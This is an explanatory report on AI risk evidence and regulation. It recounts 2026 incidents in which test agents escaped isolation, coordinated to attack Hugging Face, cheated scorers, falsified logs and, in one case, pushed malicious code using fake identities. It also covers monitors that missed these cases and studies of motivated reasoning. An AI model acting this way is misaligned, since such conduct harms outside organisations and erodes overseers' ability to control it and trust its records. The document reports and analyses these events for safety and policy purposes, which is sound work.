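Repeating the Princeton test on more papers with each new generation of models would show whether AI was becoming better at open-ended research. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who worries about rapid progress, discussed a related test of whether skills learned in games, programming and simulations carry over to messy real tasks. Cotra asked what Narayanan would conclude if a small team built an agent that could reliably plan a wedding but was too slow and expensive to sell. He said that would be very convincing, because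 the cost would soon fall.

Cotra and Narayanan disagreed most about what people outside the companies would notice. Cotra fears that companies will use AI almost entirely to develop better AI, so that most of its effects on the rest of the world arrive late and close together. Narayanan expects those effects to be gradual whatever happens inside the companies. But they agreed on what evidence would matter. Cotra proposed giving outsiders the results of companies' internal productivity trials and records of whether companies let AI lead teams or move large sums of money. Narayanan said that signs of rapid, broad deference to AI would substantially change his views.

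Measuring research directly is important because ability scores would be slow to show an acceleration. In the simple model, the first two doublings take about 27 months at r = 0.7 and 22 months at r = 1.3, and the timing of a few product releases could easily explain that five-month gap. The difference is obvious after five doublings, which take 95 months at r = 0.7 and 41 at r = 1.3, but by then the faster process is less than two years from the point where the model breaks down.

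## What systems short of superintelligence have done so far

Automated systems that were not superintelligent have already caused serious unintended harm. In 2026, models taking security tests broke into real organizations' computers in several incidents. Whether such failures could grow into an existential catastrophe depends on how they began, how far they spread and how people stopped them. A market crash in 2010 shows that a fast and costly failure can require little intelligence.

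### The flash crash of 2010

On May 6, 2010, the main US share indexes fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. In a joint report that September, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission said that one program played a central role. A mutual fund company was using it to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its rate of selling by the amount of trading in the previous minute, without regard to price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which increased the amount of trading, so the program sold faster. Norbert Wiener's hypothetical bottle factory fails in a similar way, because its program doesn't account for whether the bottles can be sold.

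The futures exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. About 15 minutes later, most shares were back near their earlier prices. Exchanges canceled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. US prosecutors later charged a British trader with contributing to the crash by placing orders he never meant to execute, so the program was not the only cause.

The crash supports the view that danger depends on deployment. The program could do harm because its owner let it sell billions of dollars of contracts without regard to price, and a simple circuit breaker helped stop the fall. But the damage, unlike a missile launch, was easy to reverse because it consisted mostly of prices and records of trades.

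### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, on virtual computers that it meant to isolate from the internet. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

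Many agents that got stuck found a way to leave messages for other agents, although OpenAI had intended each one to work alone, and found a way onto the internet. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research.

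The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also took full administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to cheat that gave them the correct answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer did not make that check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

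Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, as OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement. OpenAI's monitoring did not flag suspicious activity until July 19, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. In late May, a team at OpenAI had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. They rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the messages. By July 8, the agents had set up a new message board.

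OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It blamed training that had sometimes rewarded cheating, the agents' persistence at impossible tasks, their unauthorized communication and their habit of adopting one another's goals. It also blamed itself for leaving out its usual protections. In later tests, using ChatGPT's normal setup could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. The company also found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though this may overstate how well the monitoring works, since by then OpenAI knew what to look for.

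METR's account is more independent, but it has limits too. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report. METR's most worrying finding was that the agents under investigation looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records METR evaluated contained small falsifications. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but human investigators rely on the same records.

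The incident also bears on whether many copies of an AI would share an aim, as Karnofsky's takeover argument requires. These agents had different tasks, and OpenAI had not told them to cooperate, yet hundreds joined the same project, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the others. But the agents also disrupted one another's work, and some refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

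### Anthropic's four incidents

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had entered the systems of real organizations. It later found a fourth, from January 2026. The security firm Irregular had built all the tests, which asked a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that limit hacking in Anthropic's public products.

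| Model | What it did | How it treated evidence that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library; 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly described the environment as simulated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name matched its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real but assumed that it was a permitted target |
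| An internal research model | Broke into accounts that had nothing to do with the test | Concluded that it was on a copy of the internet, then stopped when it realized that it was not |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |

Anthropic first treated the incidents as mostly operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. In September, it withdrew that judgment and concluded that the models had reasoned with bias, interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and had acted recklessly, pursuing the task even when this could do harm. When researchers reran the Mythos 5 case from various points with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked unless the evidence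 was unambiguous. The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck, since that model continued in most reruns.

Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide its actions. It also concluded that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. The filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three main attacks. A separate monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. This is a problem for using AI systems to supervise one another, since one model's mistaken reasoning can mislead another.

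Other companies have reported similar cases. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited a real website during one of Irregular's tests, again because of a configuration error, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*. Meta said one of its models had hacked a real system in testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Meta's August statement concerned an outside firm's test of Muse Spark 1.1. In September, Google said one of its models had gained unauthorized access to three outside systems. These cases make it hard to blame one company's training methods for such incidents.

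### The UK AI Security Institute's July case

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident between July 25 and 28. It gave seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network, in 122 runs. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access so that the test would resemble a real attack, and it had switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking.

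In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project, then created false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anthropic had found nothing like this in its own four cases.

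The maintainer refused the code. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, had warned him that it contained malware, and the agent had used another false account to try to discredit Demir, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of July 28 and stopped all the runs within an hour. It found no resulting real-world harm.

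UK AISI accepted that its own choices had contributed to what the agents did. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the challenge look unsolvable by legitimate means, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. The institute also concluded that several attempts came close to succeeding, and that they failed because people were alert, not because a technical barrier stopped them. A more persuasive agent or a busier maintainer might have changed the outcome.

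### Whether better information would have stopped the attack

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether Mythos 5 attacked only because it was confused about who was real. They took the model's summary of its work just before it submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer and the internet were real, and let the model continue. A simulator supplied all the responses, so nothing reached the outside world. They ran the test 25 times at each of nine levels of added information.

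When the summary contained all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 trials. But once it contained about four of them, the model usually answered, when the researchers stopped and asked it directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly ruled out the attack, and the model still continued in 3 of 25 trials. They note that such a rule would normally appear in a model's original instructions, not in a summary, so this result may exaggerate how often a model would ignore a rule.

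The researchers describe the pattern as motivated reasoning. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the project's maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file was no evidence either way. The researchers looked for clearly invalid arguments in the models' answers, and every one they found favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

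The researchers also gave eight models 100 simulated scenarios, each with a tempting route through an outsider's software. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider and, when it did not, the reason that appeared most often in its written reasoning.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
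| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the rules |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the rules |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the rules |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the rules |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the rules |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The models all faced the same scenarios, so the range from 0% to 60% reflects differences between the models, not in their access. Ability mattered, but more capable models did not always try more often. GPT-5.5 has a perfect record in the table, but it mostly held back because the attack looked difficult, so a more able version with the same inclinations might have gone ahead. Claude Opus 5 is more capable than Opus 4.8 but tried much less often.

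The low rates for newer Anthropic models are encouraging but hard to interpret. These models were much more likely to suspect that the researchers were testing their conduct than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer models may be better behaved, or they may be better at recognizing a test. GPT-6 Astra's 32%, however, may overstate how often it would act this way toward real people, because in 89% of runs its reasoning correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

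Anthropic's replay of the July case showed a similar contrast between models. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of reruns, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

### Cheating among agents and a trial in biology

In the Hugging Face attack, agents seem to have picked up bad behavior from one another. According to METR, more than 50 agents found the main message board within a few hours of its first message, and by the afternoon of July 11 the vast majority of those using it were taking part in the attack. OpenAI describes one agent that paused after recognizing that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and continued.

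The incident cannot show what the agents would have done without the messages. Many of them found the board because they were already looking for a way to cheat, so it may have attracted agents inclined to misbehave as well as influencing them. Still, a company that tests one agent at a time could miss behavior that appears only when hundreds can communicate. This supports Critch and Krueger's warning that a combination of systems can be dangerous even when no single system is.

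A trial of AI help in biology gave much less cause for concern. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (February 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone while attempting a core set of tasks in a real laboratory. About 5% of the group with AI completed the set, compared with about 7% of the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

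So few people in either group completed all the tasks that the trial could have detected only a very large effect on that outcome. The group with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and much stronger models have appeared since the mid-2025 ones used in the trial. Even so, the trial is direct evidence that a model can contain a great deal of biological knowledge without enabling a beginner to apply it. This counts against a simple version of the misuse argument, in which an attacker lacks only access to a knowledgeable model. The trial does not cover trained biologists, who already have the practical skills that the novices struggled with.

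### How the evidence bears on each view

The 2026 incidents show that an AI system does not need to surpass people in general to take harmful action that nobody directed. In these incidents, agents with modest goals sought access and resources as a means to those goals, which Bostrom could only predict. OpenAI reported that some of its agents stopped working on their own tasks and pursued credentials and information that might be useful to the group. Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number that it needed to register an email address. Gallow's doubts about the instrumental convergence thesis concerned goals picked at random, but these goals were ordinary test questions, which makes the examples more relevant to the systems that companies build.

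None of the incidents came close to an existential catastrophe. People regained control every time, so the permanence objection still applies. The damage was limited partly because the agents' goals were so limited. If a group of agents had tried to stay on OpenAI's computers and used its skill at falsifying records to hide from staff, it would have been harder to remove. The incidents do not show whether it would have succeeded.

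Supporters of the deployment view can point to the configuration errors, the missing safeguards and OpenAI's hundredfold reduction. The models could already hack, and gained the power to harm outsiders when a connection was open. But the Hugging Face incident fits this account less well. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment and believed it was secure, yet the agents got out on their own. Narayanan and Kapoor find this kind of case, in which agents gain access nobody granted, the hardest to answer. OpenAI could have had better barriers, but it employs many of the world's AI specialists and still missed the warning signs for weeks, so a less expert organization would probably do worse.

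Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to do harm mainly when people deploy it. But these incidents all happened during testing, some with models that no customer had ever used. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably reply that running a model for days on a computer with a path to the internet is a kind of deployment, whatever the company calls it. If so, rules about publicly released products would miss some of the most dangerous uses.

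People who think the danger begins with superintelligence see the incidents as a preview of the problem rather than an instance of it. Every repair was possible because the systems could not prevent it, as the first-try argument would predict. The companies also failed to foresee this behavior, which strengthens Kokotajlo's claim that they cannot reliably control their present systems. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release testing had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

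The incidents also weaken the part of Bostrom's case in which weak systems behave well and people draw the wrong conclusion. These systems, though short of superintelligence, behaved badly, people caught them, and the companies changed their training and security as a result. Early failures like these can give people a chance to learn, but the outcome would be less reassuring if newer models had mainly learned to recognize tests.

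It is unclear how common such behavior is. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs in the institute's challenge, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The two rates come from different tasks and models, so neither is a good estimate for AI in general. Both come from tests that asked the models to hack, and Anthropic thinks the same behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. But outsiders know only what companies and testers find and choose to publish. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder.

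### Events that would count strongly for or against each view

A failure that people could not reverse would be the strongest evidence for the view that catastrophe does not require superintelligence. For example, a group of agents, each no better than a skilled person at most things, might keep running on stolen computers for a year while governments and companies tried to remove them. That would show that recovery can fail, though it would not be an existential catastrophe. If the biology trial were repeated and current models helped many novices complete the whole set of tasks, the case about misuse would be stronger. If systems short of superintelligence kept causing accidents for another decade and people contained each one quickly, the view would look weaker.

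The strongest evidence against the deployment view would be a breach that happened with every recommended protection in place. The 2026 incidents do not qualify, because in each one somebody had left out an important safeguard. If a model escaped from a properly isolated system during live monitoring, better procedures would no longer be an adequate answer. The view would gain support if the same basic barriers contained several generations of much more capable models, even when expert teams deliberately tried to help the models escape.

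A small treacherous turn would be evidence for the superintelligence view. In such a turn, a model with a long, clean record would begin to act against its developers soon after it became able to get away with it. Researchers could look for this by giving models an apparent chance to act against their developers undetected, but the chance would have to convince models that are increasingly good at spotting tests. An alignment method that was developed on weaker models and worked as predicted, the first time, on much stronger ones would be evidence against the view. If this happened repeatedly as models overtook their supervisors in one field after another, the first-try argument would be much weaker.

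## Where laws and safety policies draw the line

Most events that would settle the dispute would come too late to help anyone write a rule, so regulators and companies need something they can measure while there is still time to act. Some of the lines they have drawn depend on general ability, meaning how well a system does across many kinds of task. Others depend on the ability to cause a specific harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, on the amount of computing used to train a model, or on harm itself, such as a number of deaths.

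The four lines become measurable at different times. A developer knows roughly how much computing a training run will use before starting it. Nobody can test a model's abilities until it is at least partly trained, and deaths can be counted only after they occur. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on September 23, 2026, uses three of the four lines.

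### Two versions of the superintelligence ban

The bill would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". A system counts as superintelligence if it meets either a test for general ability or a test for the ability to disempower humanity.

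Sanders and Casar changed their bill's test of general ability within three weeks. Their one-page summary of September 3, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", along with systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The September 23 release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". The bill seems to follow the later wording, since Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, paraphrases it as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks.

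The main objection to the September 3 wording is that it also covers AGI. Google DeepMind defines AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and the "broad range" of tasks in the bill could be fewer than most. The bill would therefore have treated AGI as superintelligence, which is far more capable, and banned something several companies openly say they are trying to build. It might also have applied to a product already on sale. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and the company's president said it could qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

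Removing the word "match" formally answers the objection, but the later wording still doesn't specify which humans a system has to beat. If it means the average adult, some of today's models may already qualify. If it means the best person in each field, the threshold is much higher, though still lower than the October 2025 statement's threshold of outperforming all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The later wording also fits uneven systems badly. A system that beat everyone in 55% of fields and performed very poorly in the rest would be illegal, although few people would call it AGI, let alone superintelligence.

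A supporter could defend the lower line as a safety margin. If AI skilled at AI research can soon produce something much stronger, a ban that covered only finished superintelligences would come too late. This is a sensible reason to stop earlier, but it is a reason to ban AGI. The sponsors should have to defend the policy as an AGI ban, because someone who supports banning machines far beyond human ability has not necessarily agreed to ban machines that match it.

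### What the disempowerment test would catch

The other test is what a system could do to humanity. The September 3 summary described AI systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government. The September 23 release added destroying humanity and dropped "undermining". Dropping that word was an improvement, because a network of propaganda bots could undermine a government without coming close to disempowering humanity.

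The release refers only to capabilities sufficient to destroy or disempower humanity. The bill keeps the requirement that the system could plan and carry this out, according to Stan and the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The difference matters for a system that knows only biology, which might design a pathogen that could kill everyone but would need people to plan the attack and release it.

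| System | Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range (September 3) | Exceeds humans across most domains (September 23) | Can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI equal to a well-educated adult at every mental task | Yes | No | Probably not as a single copy |
| AI better than everyone in 55% of fields and poor in the rest | Yes | Yes | Depends on which fields |
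| AI expert only in designing pathogens | No | No | Probably not without people to help |
| A hundred million cooperating copies of a human-level AI | Yes | Unclear | Possibly |
| A superintelligence switched off on an isolated computer | Yes | Yes | Depends on whether the test includes its access |

Karnofsky worried about the case of a hundred million copies of an AI. The September 23 release refers to "an AI", which might suggest that officials should judge each copy alone. Under federal law, the singular in a statute normally includes the plural, so a court would probably consider the copies together.

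The disempowerment test is closer to what people fear than the general-ability test, and it doesn't require superintelligence. It is also much harder to apply, because nobody can run an experiment to see whether a system could overthrow humanity. Officials would have to infer the answer from narrower tests of hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons design. The answer would also depend on the system's access and on human defenses, so a model that was legal one year could become illegal the next because governments had given it control of their power grids. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, the test is partly about power, although it is worded as a test of capability.

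The criminal penalties make this uncertainty more serious. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids. A developer also could not be sure whether a model met either test until it had already trained the model.

### The rest of the bill

The bill also has rules that apply whether or not anyone recognizes a system as superintelligent. It would immediately pause work on advanced AI, which its section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to Stan. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

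An operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would take about 317 years to perform 10^25, and 10,000 such chips would take about 12 days. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, its 2023 model. The pause would therefore reach systems far below superintelligence. Casar said that the pause would not affect all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

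Casar also pointed to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include being able to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. He told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams. These specific abilities are easier to test for than either definition of superintelligence, and they set a much lower threshold. For example, OpenAI's agents tried to falsify records of what they had done during the summer's incidents, which is a form of deceiving humans.

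Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill would ban. The release supports this, stating that AI models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI. Whether present models would become illegal depends on what the department would do about a precursor. Casar described a ban, but Stan reports that the summary lists self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, and according to the release, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, a much milder remedy than jailing a model's developer.

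The sponsors' first press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, had gone further by including systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" in the ban on superintelligence. Moving such abilities into a separate category made the bill clearer. A fairly weak program could resist being shut down, and calling it a superintelligence would make the word useless as a warning.

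The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and the Associated Press gave it little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress. Several current employees of AI companies endorsed it. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for a "more measured approach".

Senator Josh Hawley's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would have the Energy Department test advanced systems. It defines superintelligence as AI that can work independently for long periods, matches or exceeds human performance in most domains, and has the potential to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. This definition is narrower, even though it includes the word "match", because a system must meet all three conditions, so one that equaled people at everything but could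 not modify itself would not qualify.

### How companies use capability thresholds

AI companies promised to pause or stop development at certain thresholds before Congress considered setting any. A letter to the companies from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes three of these promises. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releases whenever its ability to scale up its models outpaced its safety procedures. In 2025, Meta said it would stop developing a model that reached a "critical risk threshold" if it could not reduce the risk, and OpenAI said it would halt development at a critical level of capability until strong safeguards were in place. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and no longer promises to pause regardless of what its competitors do.

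Most of these policies use capability thresholds as stand-ins for risk. A company starts with a possible harm, such as a disease spread by an attacker who would otherwise lack the skill. It works out which model ability would supply that skill, designs tests for that ability, and decides which safeguards a model must have once tests show it has the ability. The company can decide that a model with that ability would be too dangerous to release without safeguards even if it doesn't know how many such attackers there are.

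Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could significantly help a well-supported team of experts make a new type that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did. According to the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report Anthropic publishes with a new model, the company treated that model as having reached the lower threshold in September 2026. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

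The thresholds determine which safeguards apply, and the same model can be released with different safeguards. Anthropic sells the model behind Mythos 5.2 to the general public as Claude Fable 5.2, with strong protections against misuse in biology and hacking. Organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2. Both versions have the same underlying ability but give users different access to it, so a policy with capability thresholds also controls how models are deployed.

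Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold requires judgment. In 2025, Anthropic asked people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored about 25%, and those who used Claude Opus 4 scored about 63%, or about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had estimated that a fivefold improvement would mean significant additional risk and that an improvement of 2.8 times or less would mean little additional risk. It applied stricter safeguards anyway, because the result was too close to the threshold to rule out danger.

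That was a cautious decision, but the test measured written plans, and in the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, AI help made no significant difference to how many novices finished the laboratory work. A model can therefore do well on such a test while adding less risk than the score suggests. A company's trial can also understate the risk, because its participants may be less determined than a real attacker or less practiced at getting useful answers from a model.

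The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's judgment about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. If each model is a little better than the last, a company can set its line somewhat below the dangerous level and have a generation or two of warning. But if one model jumps from well below the line to far above it, the first test that shows a problem will be on a model that already has the dangerous ability.

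### Thresholds of probability and severity

A company could instead set a limit on the risk of harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, give the example of a rule that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They consider such thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they directly limit what people care about. The same limit could also apply whatever the source of the risk, so a weak model with a great deal of access would reach it before a strong model with none if the weak model was riskier.

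Regulators in other industries set numerical targets for how rarely serious failures should happen. American regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one serious accident to a reactor's core in 10,000 years of operation. Engineers can estimate these rates because they have long records of how parts fail, and because parts don't try to evade inspection, as an advanced AI might.

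AI has no comparable record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator allows a model to add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a successful biological attack. Suppose also that ten people a year make a serious attempt, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. Under that limit, the model could add at most another 1 in 100,000 to each attempt's chance of success, which would double it. A developer could run a trial with novices and refuse to release any model that more than doubled their success rate.

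But nobody knows whether there are ten attempts. If there are 100, the rule lets the model raise each attacker's chances by only 10%. If there is one, the rule lets the model make the attacker 11 times as likely to succeed. A tenfold error in the number of attempts is easily possible for something so rare and secret, and it would make the rule much stricter or much laxer. The chance of an AI takeover is even harder to estimate, because it depends on the system's goals and nothing like it has ever happened. A regulator could not treat a personal estimate such as Hubinger's as a measurement.

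Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung therefore recommend, as a compromise, that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and for now base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. This is good advice partly because it makes a company's assumptions visible, so outsiders can object to, for example, a published guess that ten people a year would attempt an attack. They cannot tell how much risk a company has accepted if it publishes only the capability that triggers its safeguards. Koessler and his co-authors also think regulators have a better claim than companies to decide how much risk is too much, since the public bears most of it.

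At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to publish the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends how to set them. Raman and colleagues advise aiming for "good, not perfect" thresholds, because waiting for reliable data would mean having no limits while the systems improved. They propose limits in eight areas, including the usual ones, such as weapons, hacking and model autonomy, but also discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. If Kasirzadeh is right that smaller harms can accumulate into an existential catastrophe, the last two are important, though they would be the hardest to express as a single probability.

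### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on general-purpose models based on their capabilities, using computing power as a proxy. The duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes from a model's high-impact capabilities and could spread widely, with serious effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises as the best models improve and has no fixed relationship to human ability.

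Officials can't easily compare every model with the most advanced ones, so the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model isn't dangerous despite the computing used. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on evidence such as test results and number of users. Officials therefore use the threshold to choose which models to examine first, but evidence about a model can outweigh it.

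Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began on August 2, 2025, with a longer deadline for older models, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply. It names four risks that companies must always consider: loss of control, hacking, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

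The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that has led to a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. If an AI broke into a company's servers but did no lasting damage, the break-in might not count. The European Commission's guidance does include cybersecurity breaches, but it does not bind companies or courts, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains. LawAI supports the wider reading because the reports are meant to inform governments of risks that companies would otherwise keep to themselves. A narrow reading would leave out the incidents most useful for preventing worse ones.

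### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers developers based on how much computing power they use and defines the risk they must manage by the harm that could result. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. The total includes later fine-tuning, so a company can't avoid the law by splitting training into stages. Any company that trains such a model must publish basic information when it releases one and report certain incidents. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including the capability thresholds they use.

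The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

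The law puts a number on severity but not on probability, so it does not set a full risk threshold. It also does not forbid a company from releasing a model that the company considers risky. Each company chooses its own thresholds and must keep to what it publishes or face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with billions in revenue, the embarrassment of breaking its public promises may matter more than the fine.

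SB 53's threshold is also far below existential catastrophe, since an accident that killed 60 people would meet it. Yet the law would not cover some existential dangers. Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing influence to AI over many years, without any single incident, and a company could comply fully with SB 53 while contributing to that outcome. The European definition is broad enough to cover this because it includes effects on society as a whole, but it has no figure for deciding when those effects are serious enough.

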